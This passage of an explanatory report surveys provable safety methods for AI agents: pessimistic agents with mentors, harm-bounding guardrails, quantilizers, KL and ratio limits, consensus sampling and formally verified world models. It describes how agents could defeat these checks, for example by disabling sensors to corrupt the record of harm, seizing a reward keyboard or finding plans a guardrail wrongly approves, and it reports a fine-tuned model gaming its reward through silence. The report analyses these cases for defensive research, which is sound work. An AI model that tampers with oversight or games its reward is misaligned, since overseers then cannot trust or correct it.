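4. If this estimate beats the worst-case value of the agent's own plan by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

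Suppose the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of 0.5, the estimate for the mentor is 0.8, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The agent then has a 15% chance of deferring.

The agent needs the mentor because pessimism discourages it from trying anything new by itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would, and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They give no convergence rate for either result.

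The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the deletion of a company's last backup. It covers any event that a program with set limits on time and memory could recognize from the history of actions and observations. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. With high probability, the agent is never the first to cause the event, although the mentor might be.

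The proof uses a copy of the true world that is identical until the event happens, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then, the two predict the same observations, so no data can change the ratio of their weights. Testers can't tell "safe" from "saferous" for the same reason, but here the problem protects people, because a long uneventful record can't rule out the copy.

Call the ratio of their weights c and the true world's prior weight w. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true world's weight never falls below δw, so until the event happens the copy's weight never falls below cδw. The models that the agent ignores hold less than 1 − β of the total weight. If 1 − β is smaller than cδw, the copy is too heavy to be among them. Any plan that causes the event at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers to the mentor. Solving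 for δ gives

probability of never causing the event first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

### How much pessimism the bound requires

The copy's prior weight is c × w. If that weight is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, 1 − β must be about 10⁻¹¹ to keep the probability of failure below 1%. The agent may then ignore only models that together hold less than a hundred-billionth of the posterior weight.

Even 2⁻³⁰ is a generous prior weight. If the prior halves a model's weight for each bit of its description, a model with that weight has to describe both the world and the event in 30 bits, or about four characters of text. If the description takes 1,000 bits, 1 − β has to be about 10⁻³⁰³.

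Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a high weight on the true world. This can raise w a lot, but c stays the same until the event happens. If w rises to one half and the event takes 20 extra bits to describe, 1 − β still has to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

A single value of β protects at once against every event whose copy has enough prior weight. Unfortunately, these events include harmless and beneficial ones, so an agent that won't be the first to delete the last backup may also refuse to be the first to use a better backup system.

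The theorem also doesn't cover events that the mentor triggers, and the agent can influence those. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns one half. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer will eventually be 99% sure that the choices aren't fair coin flips. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become so sure. Yet the theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't make the choice that finally convinces the observer. The mentor will probably make it, with an ordinary coin flip, after the agent's choices have nearly convinced the observer. Similarly, a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe alone could complete one that the agent had nearly set up.

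### Bounding the harm of a single action

Bengio and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) apply the same idea to a guardrail, which checks the actions proposed by any agent and blocks those whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. They compare the world models to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. If all members are equally credible, the only safe estimate of the risk is the highest one any member gives, but if some are less credible, the guardrail can ignore those whose theories have become implausible enough.

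Their first bound (Proposition 3.3) is for i.i.d. data. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that model, and selects the model with the highest product. After enough data, the true model has the highest weight. From then on, any other model can have the highest product only if it predicts at least as much harm as the true one. For example, suppose the true model has a weight of 0.6 and gives a 1% chance of harm, and a rival has a weight of 0.3 and gives 10%. The products are 0.006 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses 10%, above the true value of 1%.

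However, the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. The i.i.d. assumption also fails for most agents, because their actions change what they observe next.

The second bound (Proposition 4.5) drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm under any model it has kept. If

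α < δ × prior weight of the true model

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model is always among those it keeps. The estimate is therefore never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. With a prior weight of 1% and a δ of 5%, α has to be below 0.05%.

Developers don't need a precise definition of harm to use this approach. If a written safety rule is ambiguous, each interpretation can be part of a different world model, and the guardrail will use the most pessimistic plausible model. But at least one model in the set has to contain the right interpretation.

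The threshold also has to suit the length of the deployment, because risk accumulates with each action. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing harm, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails on a game with ten levers, or arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each reward includes random noise. The agent observes each arm's features but has to infer the hidden list from the rewards. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough for exact Bayesian calculation.

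If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward in a typical game, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety, much as a company's pursuit of profit might. Each game lasts up to 25 steps, but ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The experiment consisted of 10,000 games for each setting, with each explosion counted as a death.

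The results for the second guardrail depended strongly on α:

| Setting | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| α near 0 | Few | Low, because the guardrail rejected almost every action |
| Intermediate α | Similar to using the average prediction | Similar to using the average prediction |
| α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower as early deaths cut games short |

The drop in reward at high α occurred when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% estimated chance of an explosion. At that threshold, even a guardrail that knew the hidden list allowed many deaths, though it allowed almost none when the threshold was low enough. The first guardrail was about as cautious as the second guardrail with a low α, even though the data weren't i.i.d.

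At intermediate settings, the second guardrail was not clearly better than one that averaged all the models' predictions. Sometimes it had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite. The theorem is little help in choosing such a setting. Each list has a prior weight of 1 in 1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. If α is above about 1 in 1,000, the theorem guarantees nothing.

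Overall accuracy isn't enough to justify a higher α. A separate test compared the guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities while the agent chose arms at random. Even with a large α, the estimate was at least as high as the true probability much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. The overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions, where they matter least.

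### Tampering with the record of harm

A guardrail learns about harm from a record, such as a sensor log or a human report. Suppose one world model predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the record will show harm. As long as the record is accurate, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor the first over the second.

If an agent then disables a sensor and causes damage, the record shows no harm. If the first model gave such a record a 1% chance and the second gave it 99%, this one observation shifts the odds between them 99-fold toward the second. The tampering therefore trains the guardrail to equate harm with what the record shows. After that, an agent could keep the sensor off and cause further damage, and the second model would predict no harm.

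Bengio and colleagues argue that pessimism can prevent the first act of tampering. Until the record fails, a guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both models. If the first model predicts harm from tampering, the guardrail will use that estimate and block the attempt, even though the second model predicts no harm. This protects the record only before its first failure, and only if a model can identify the particular kind of tampering. For instance, the power-grid agent that weakened its own simulator would pass a guardrail whose models all classified the change as routine maintenance.

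Cohen and Hutter make a similar but informal argument about rewards. Suppose operators type an agent's reward on a keyboard. The agent's experience fits two models of what its reward is, the number typed or the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would judge that plan by the operators' satisfaction, which would presumably be low. They caution that reassuring arguments like this one need more rigor than worrying ones, and they don't claim to have settled the matter.

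### When the true model is missing

All these guarantees require the true world model to be on the agent's list. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise with a fair coin, where the only models with any prior weight give heads a probability of 60% or 40%. The posterior swings between the two models forever, giving each one a probability close to 1 infinitely often. After 10,000 flips, a typical surplus of 100 tails gives odds of about 10¹⁷ to 1 for the 40% model. If heads means harm, a guardrail with any practical cutoff would then keep only that model and estimate the probability of harm at 40%, although the true probability is 50%.

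Cohen and Hutter include every world model that a program can approximate, a class broad enough that assuming it contains the true model is fairly harmless. But then the true model may have a tiny prior weight, which requires extreme pessimism, and nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for i.i.d. data, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth. But a model can be close overall and still be badly wrong about a rare harm. They also propose working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single model has to describe the whole world. They haven't yet derived bounds for this.

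### The cost of calculation and approximation

Even with a short list of models, planning takes a lot of computation. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm examines every possible future up to a horizon. If each step has only ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward, planning 22 steps ahead means examining 10²² futures. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is practical only for very simple lists of models, and hope that better methods for Bayesian reasoning will make it more practical.

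Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior in advance, so that the guardrail can quickly evaluate each action an agent proposes. Researchers have used this approach to infer causal structures and to sample from difficult distributions in language models. A network could also learn to generate plausible world models that predict a high risk of harm, which would speed up the search for the worst case. But finding every model above the cutoff is much harder than estimating the posterior, and missing one dangerous model is enough to invalidate the bound.

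The network's errors may also be easy to exploit. If it wrongly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000 and an agent proposes 10,000 different dangerous plans, about ten will pass. An agent may find such plans without intending to deceive, simply by searching for high rewards, because a wrongly approved plan can earn a reward that blocked plans can't. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for this. They also have no bound on how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks, though they suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe ones.

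A later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), bounds harm as estimated under the Bayesian posterior instead of harm in the true world.

### Simpler pessimistic agents

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) widens the range of rewards the agent considers possible instead of searching for the worst model. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's world models allow a reward of −L, where L is very large. The agent averages over its models as usual. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel action and, under some of its models, a great deal to lose.

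A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward, on a normalized scale, falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. Otherwise, the agent maximizes its expected reward.

The safety guarantee depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own plan never triggers the event before a mentor does. This holds with certainty, whereas Cohen and Hutter's result allows a small probability of failure. The guarantee also doesn't depend on how complicated the world is. If K + C is 30, L has to be about a billion. Making L 1,000 times larger extends the protection to the first 36 occurrences of the event.

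The drawback of this pessimism is a weak performance guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the agent's total squared shortfall against its best mentor over T steps, and the bound includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). The shortfall at each step is at most 1, so the total can't exceed T. If L is a billion, the bound is therefore uninformative until T is above 10⁵⁶ steps. An agent might catch up with its mentors much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

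This agent also cannot be computed exactly, and it avoids beneficial novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate the required reasoning well enough, and call for experiments to measure the trade-off between safety and performance. They add that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives a more practical rule for an agent that already has a safe policy to fall back on. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred, the cost of the action, and a pessimistic estimate of the cost of following the safe policy from then on. It takes the action only if the total is within a budget, and otherwise follows the safe policy. With a budget of 10, for example, an agent that has incurred a cost of 6 can take an action that costs 1 if the pessimistic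 estimate for the safe policy afterwards is at most 3.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected cost stays within its budget in every episode. The agent has to estimate only one pessimistic cost instead of searching through every possible world. But a small chance of a very large loss can still fit within a budget on expected cost. The guarantee requires the safe policy to remain safe from whatever state the agent's earlier actions have led to, and the pessimistic estimate to be at least as high as the true cost.

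## Staying close to a trusted policy

Besides serving as a fallback, a safe policy can help bound the risk from a new one. If a trusted policy rarely causes a catastrophe, a new policy that stays close enough to it can't cause one much more often. This argument doesn't require anyone to define harm or list world models, but its strength depends heavily on how developers measure closeness.

### Quantilizers

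Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple version, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's servers, and the trusted policy is to do what a careful engineer would do. An agent that maximizes its own estimate of the space freed might delete the backups. A quantilizer ranks the engineer's possible actions by the same estimate and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the engineer's choices. It then picks one at random, favoring the actions the engineer would take more often.

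If the engineer takes action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the expected cost of the action, which is never negative. Then

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × engineer's expected cost

This is the density-ratio inequality with W equal to 1/q. It holds for every possible c, so nobody has to know which actions are dangerous. If the engineer causes a catastrophe once in a billion actions and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten million. The risk rises by the full factor of 100 if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%, which can happen if destructive actions free the most space.

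Developers can get the same limit by drawing 100 actions from the trusted policy and taking the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the 100 draws, so it is at most 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), summarizing Taylor's work, reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost limit. A policy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy does could exceed the limit, because the whole cost could lie in that action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the proof and shows that the guarantee fails if the unmeasured part of an action's value can be positive or negative without limit. The engineer's average could then look acceptable only because large benefits offset large harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions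 and drop the beneficial ones.

Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations of three tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a simulated robot hop, and playing pinball. In each task, an ordinary reinforcement learner scored high on the stated goal by behaving in a way the designer didn't want. The quantilizers beat these learners on the designer's true measure, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Only pinball met the theorem's conditions, and even there the theorem didn't strictly apply, because the trained quantilizers were approximations.

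### Many actions in a row

A catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁷ per action adds up to as much as 0.1 over a million actions, compared with 0.001 for the engineer. Even this limit assumes that the risks of separate actions add up.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular actions in a row, and the engineer takes each one independently with probability 1 in 1,000. The engineer completes the sequence with probability 10⁻⁹. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately can make each one 100 times as likely, so its probability of completing the sequence can reach 10⁻³, a million times the engineer's. Repetition can also make a harmless action dangerous. A trader who occasionally sells a large block of shares does little damage, but an agent that does so every minute might crash the market.

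MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, but it also assumes that costs are independent. Another option is to quantilize once, over complete plans. The risk of the whole plan is then at most 100 times the engineer's, whatever the sequence of actions. But the agent can choose only among the best 1% of the engineer's plans, instead of improving on the engineer at every step.

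### What a KL budget allows

Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning often use a looser measure of closeness, the KL divergence. They reward the model for good answers and subtract a penalty that grows with

KL = Σ new(a) × ln[ new(a) / trusted(a) ]

where new(a) and trusted(a) are the probabilities of answer a under the two policies. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

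To see what a limit on KL implies for catastrophes, let p be the trusted policy's probability of one and r the new policy's. Sorting all outcomes into just "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" can't increase the divergence, so

r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL

The left side equals r ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, plus r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is never below −ln 2. Therefore

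r ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove a more general version by the same two steps. The table applies the bound to a trusted policy with a catastrophe probability of 10⁻⁹. The last column solves the earlier inequality exactly, which gives the highest probability that a policy within the budget can reach:

| KL budget | Simple bound | Highest possible probability |
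|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 52% | 52% |
| 20 nats | 99.9% | 97% |

A budget of 10 nats thus allows a policy that causes a catastrophe about half the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the trusted one. Making the trusted policy safer helps little, because p appears only inside a logarithm. Even if p were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the same budget would allow a catastrophe probability of about 4%.

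A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the trusted policy. If the trusted policy's catastrophe probability is 10⁻⁹, the quantilizer's is at most 10⁻⁷, but another policy with the same divergence could have a catastrophe probability of 25%. The quantilizer makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy, whereas KL limits only the average logarithm of that ratio, which can stay small while one action becomes hundreds of millions of times as likely.

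A small KL divergence from the trusted policy also doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means a better result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a trillion of the trusted policy's answers has a reward that is too high by a million. A new policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times raises its average reward by about 10, yet diverges from the trusted policy by only about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that policies like this can reach unlimited reward with almost no divergence and no real improvement. The two reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, which makes this failure less likely for them.

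### When the trusted policy is an imitation

These bounds require the trusted policy itself, but developers usually have only a model trained to imitate it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the trusted policy. Suppose an engineer never deletes backups, but the imitator gives this action a probability of one in 1,000 because its training data couldn't rule it out. The engineer's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the engineer, because the new policy sometimes deletes backups.

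A reinforcement learner can then make these doubtful actions much more likely. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized Bayesian imitator that gives more prior weight to simpler models of the demonstrator. The imitator also gives some weight to a copy of each model that behaves identically until some new event happens, then switches to maximizing the agent's reward. Data from before the event cannot rule out these copies. Cohen and Hutter's proof uses similar copies to keep a warning plausible, but here they keep dangerous behavior plausible.

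If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the copies keep at least about a millionth of the imitator's weight. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximize its reward forever while diverging from the imitator by at most about 14 nats in total, even if no human demonstrator would ever behave that way. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of time.

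The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but the conclusion that it is dangerous also assumes that nearly maximal reward requires harmful behavior. Real language models are also not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the problem in an actual model. They fine-tuned an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the original model. The agent earned more reward when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

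With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the original model came at the start, because once the conversation was silent, the original model also predicted silence. The agent changed its line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time over the 20-nat agent's and 85% of the time over the 10-nat agent's.

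A policy that always did what the original model does once in 22,000 conversations would have a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent was probably further from the human data than from the model that imitated those data. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make the silences less frequent. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence instead of the average per token. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

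As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 1% and zero, the imitator uses zero. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help the rest of the time. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator.

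Actions the demonstrator would never take then stay impossible. But for a catastrophe the demonstrator causes with a probability of one in a billion, a 10-nat budget still allows a probability of 52%. A limit on the ratio would carry over from the imitator to the demonstrator in the same way and give a much stronger guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible.

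### Alternatives to the KL penalty

Some other measures penalize increases in the probability of rare actions more heavily than KL does. One is the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the ratio new(a)/trusted(a) under the trusted policy. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that, with a fixed budget, the highest probability a rare action can reach shrinks in proportion to √p under chi-squared, compared with 1/ln(1/p) under KL, where p is the action's probability under the trusted policy. If p is 10⁻⁹ and the budget is 1, the highest probability is about one in 32,000 under chi-squared and 5.9% under KL.

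Russo also shows that a common training method already imposes a chi-squared limit. In this method, developers train a model to imitate its own successful attempts. If the model succeeds 10% of the time and the imitation is exact, no complete answer becomes more than ten times as likely. Real training only approximates exact imitation, and a dangerous answer can still count as a success.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the ratio directly and uses data from a safe policy to set the limit. The user chooses an acceptable average loss, and the method finds how far the new policy can depart from the safe one without exceeding that loss. It then rejects some of the new policy's proposals to stay within that range. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts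 on molecules that couldn't be made.

The method requires a bounded, measurable loss, so it is harder to use for catastrophes. Even if the safe policy has a long record without a failure, its failure rate may not be zero, and the limit on the ratio multiplies the upper bound on that rate.

Developers who don't know which of their models to trust can use several at once. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s out of k models are safe. Their algorithm makes up to R attempts to produce an answer:

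1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability of this answer under every model.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If no attempt succeeds, decline to respond.

In each attempt, the chance of producing a given answer is the average of its s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed its average probability under the safe models. The risk over R attempts is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safe models. This bound holds for every definition of harm at once. If R is 5 and each safe model has a risk of 10⁻⁹, the risk per request is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹.

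Kalai and colleagues tested this with three image sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. The algorithm produced no such pictures for 30 prompts, and with four attempts per prompt it always returned an image. Thirty prompts are too few to show that the rate is low, and they present the experiment as a check that the mechanism works.

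The algorithm is useful only if the safe models give similar probabilities to the same answers, and for long texts they may almost never do so. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an accepted answer, the algorithm needs about a million attempts to respond most of the time, which raises the risk limit a millionfold. It also gives little protection against jailbreaks that work on most of the models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method to identify and exclude models that seem unsafe for a particular task.

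### What the trusted policy has to provide

Limiting the ratio keeps the new policy's catastrophe rate at most slightly above the original policy's, so developers need to know the original rate. Showing with 95% confidence that an engineer's rate is below one in a billion would take three billion trials without a catastrophe, or 5,700 years at one action a minute, day and night. Developers could combine the records of many engineers, but they would then be trusting the average engineer. If the true rate is 100 times higher than they believe, the limit on the new policy's rate is also 100 times higher. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that staying close to the original policy limits how much a flawed reward overestimates performance only if developers can assume a limit on the reward's error at each distance from that policy.

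The trusted policy must also be capable of the actions that developers want. Suppose the engineer would think of a brilliant solution once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer needs a q of about 10⁻¹² to choose it reliably. Dividing a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁹ by that q gives a limit of 1,000, which is useless for a probability. The guarantee is informative only for solutions that the trusted policy would find much more often than it would cause a catastrophe. If the engineer would never think of the solution, no quantilizer can choose it, and the guarantee sets no limit on the expected harm from a policy that does.

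## Formal world models and learned predictors as safety checks

A plan that no trusted person would think of may still be safe. To find out without trying it, developers can describe its surroundings mathematically and calculate what the plan would do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose basing safety guarantees on three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
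- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, for example by limiting the probability of some harm
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification under the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

The verifier can check a proposed action without information about how the AI system produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that modeling the world may be easier than understanding the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a good strategy.

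### Checking one action

Suppose an agent proposes moving a company's database to a new machine. The world model gives the probability of each change over the next hour:

| Current state | Copying | Stalled | Safely ended | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0% | 9.9% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Stalled | 80% | 0% | 19% | 1% |

This is a Markov model, which means that the probabilities depend only on the current state. The specification says that the probability of ever losing data must be at most 0.5%. Let c be this probability when the database is copying and s the probability when it has stalled. Then

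c = 0.001 + 0.099s

s = 0.01 + 0.8c

Solving the two equations gives a c of about 0.22%, so the verifier allows the move.

The world model can also give a range when the engineers don't know the exact probability. If they know only that a stalled copy loses data 1% to 5% of the time, the verifier has to use 5%. This raises c to 0.65%, so the verifier blocks the move. The agent could then propose making a backup first. If the backup makes every loss 100 times less likely, c falls to 0.0065% and the verifier allows the new plan.

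Real systems have far too many states to list, so the verifier needs a proof that covers many states at once. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary test suites at levels 1 and 2, and consider only the top three levels strong enough. A level 8 verifier can report how much of the space of possibilities it has covered after a limited time. Level 9 gives a proven upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

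They also recommend comparing the world model's predictions with what happens during use. If the two disagree, a trusted backup should take over, because some systems, such as a moving car, can't safely switch off.

### The error budget

A proof applies only to the model and specification it uses. Harm can happen because one of these is wrong, or even though both are right, so

total risk ≤ chance that the model or specification is wrong + risk proved under them

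If the verifier proves a risk of 10⁻⁹ and engineers are 99% sure of the model and specification, the total risk is only guaranteed to be at most about 1%. Proving a risk of 10⁻¹² instead makes almost no difference. To lower that bound to one in a million, the engineers would have to be at least 99.9999% sure. The true risk may be much lower than 1%, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't show that.

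Sharing a model also concentrates the risk. If a million agents rely on the same model, there may be a 1% chance that all million proofs are invalid at once.

Some model errors arise only at particular steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps. A policy proved safe under this model then meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

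### How far data can support the model

Engineers can estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with real events. For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, keeping the chance of a model error below one in a million requires an ε of at most one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion independent steps without an error. Testing the whole system directly would take three million runs of 1,000 steps, which is also three billion steps.

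The proof therefore reduces testing only if evidence about the model is easier to get than evidence about the system, which it often is. Engineers can check a model of their servers against ordinary operating records without letting an untrusted agent act, then use the same model to check many agents. Most model errors also do no harm, so engineers can find and correct them before a catastrophe.

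However, the records may not include the situations a new agent would create. Like direct tests, they also can't confirm very small probabilities. Errors in the specification are even harder to find this way. If the specification defines data loss as deleted files and omits corrupted ones, every prediction about deleted files can be correct while the data are ruined.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing has such limits and argue that better theory can go further. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood bridges better. The collapse rate fell more than 60-fold, but 0.4% is still far above 10⁻⁹.

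### Criticisms and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can model the most dangerous situations well enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs are about symbols, not physical objects. Engineers used formal verification to check the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software for internal bugs, but this proved nothing about whether the lander would reach the ground safely. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

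Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

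Martinez Suñe disputes Dickson's claim that proponents promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow some probability of harm. The correction is fair, but the error budget still applies to whatever probability the verifier proves.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known pathogens doesn't require a model of the human body, but it doesn't protect against new ones.

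They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out a complicated harmful plan, the world must be predictable enough to model. But the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be accurate for every plan the AI might propose.

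People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible human behaviors, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. In the database example, a set of everything an operator might do would include deleting the database. The chance of data loss would then be 100% in the worst case, and the verifier would block every plan. If the engineers left that behavior out, the proof would not cover it. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology.

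### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas has moved toward software, where modeling is easier. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a program that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The program originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

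In late 2025, the agency canceled its plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the program because it expected ordinary AI progress to soon provide many of the abilities the program needed (ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, and later dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. They will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents.

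Earlier work suggests that this is achievable. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Code is already a formal object, so engineers can reason about the program itself instead of an approximation. The proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

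The main obstacle used to be writing proofs, which took rapidly more work as systems grew. This is becoming much easier because AI systems can now write long proofs that a small, trusted program checks. The accuracy of models and specifications therefore matters more, and Ammann expects people to concentrate on auditing them, because even a valid proof doesn't make a system safe if it proves the wrong statement.

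### A learned predictor as the guardrail

If people can't write an accurate enough world model, an AI could learn one from data. But a learned model might give false answers to influence what people do. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in mid-2026, Bengio and colleagues try to design a predictor that has no such aim. Their earlier harm bounds used the worst prediction among plausible world models, whereas this predictor estimates the average prediction, weighted by how well each model fits the data.

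The predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and estimates the probability that it is true. Its training data distinguish between facts and claims. A direct measurement counts as a fact, but a sentence from a website is recorded as "this website stated that...". The predictor therefore learns to infer whether the claim is true, or why someone made it, rather than to repeat it. The paper sets requirements for this labeling but doesn't provide a complete algorithm.

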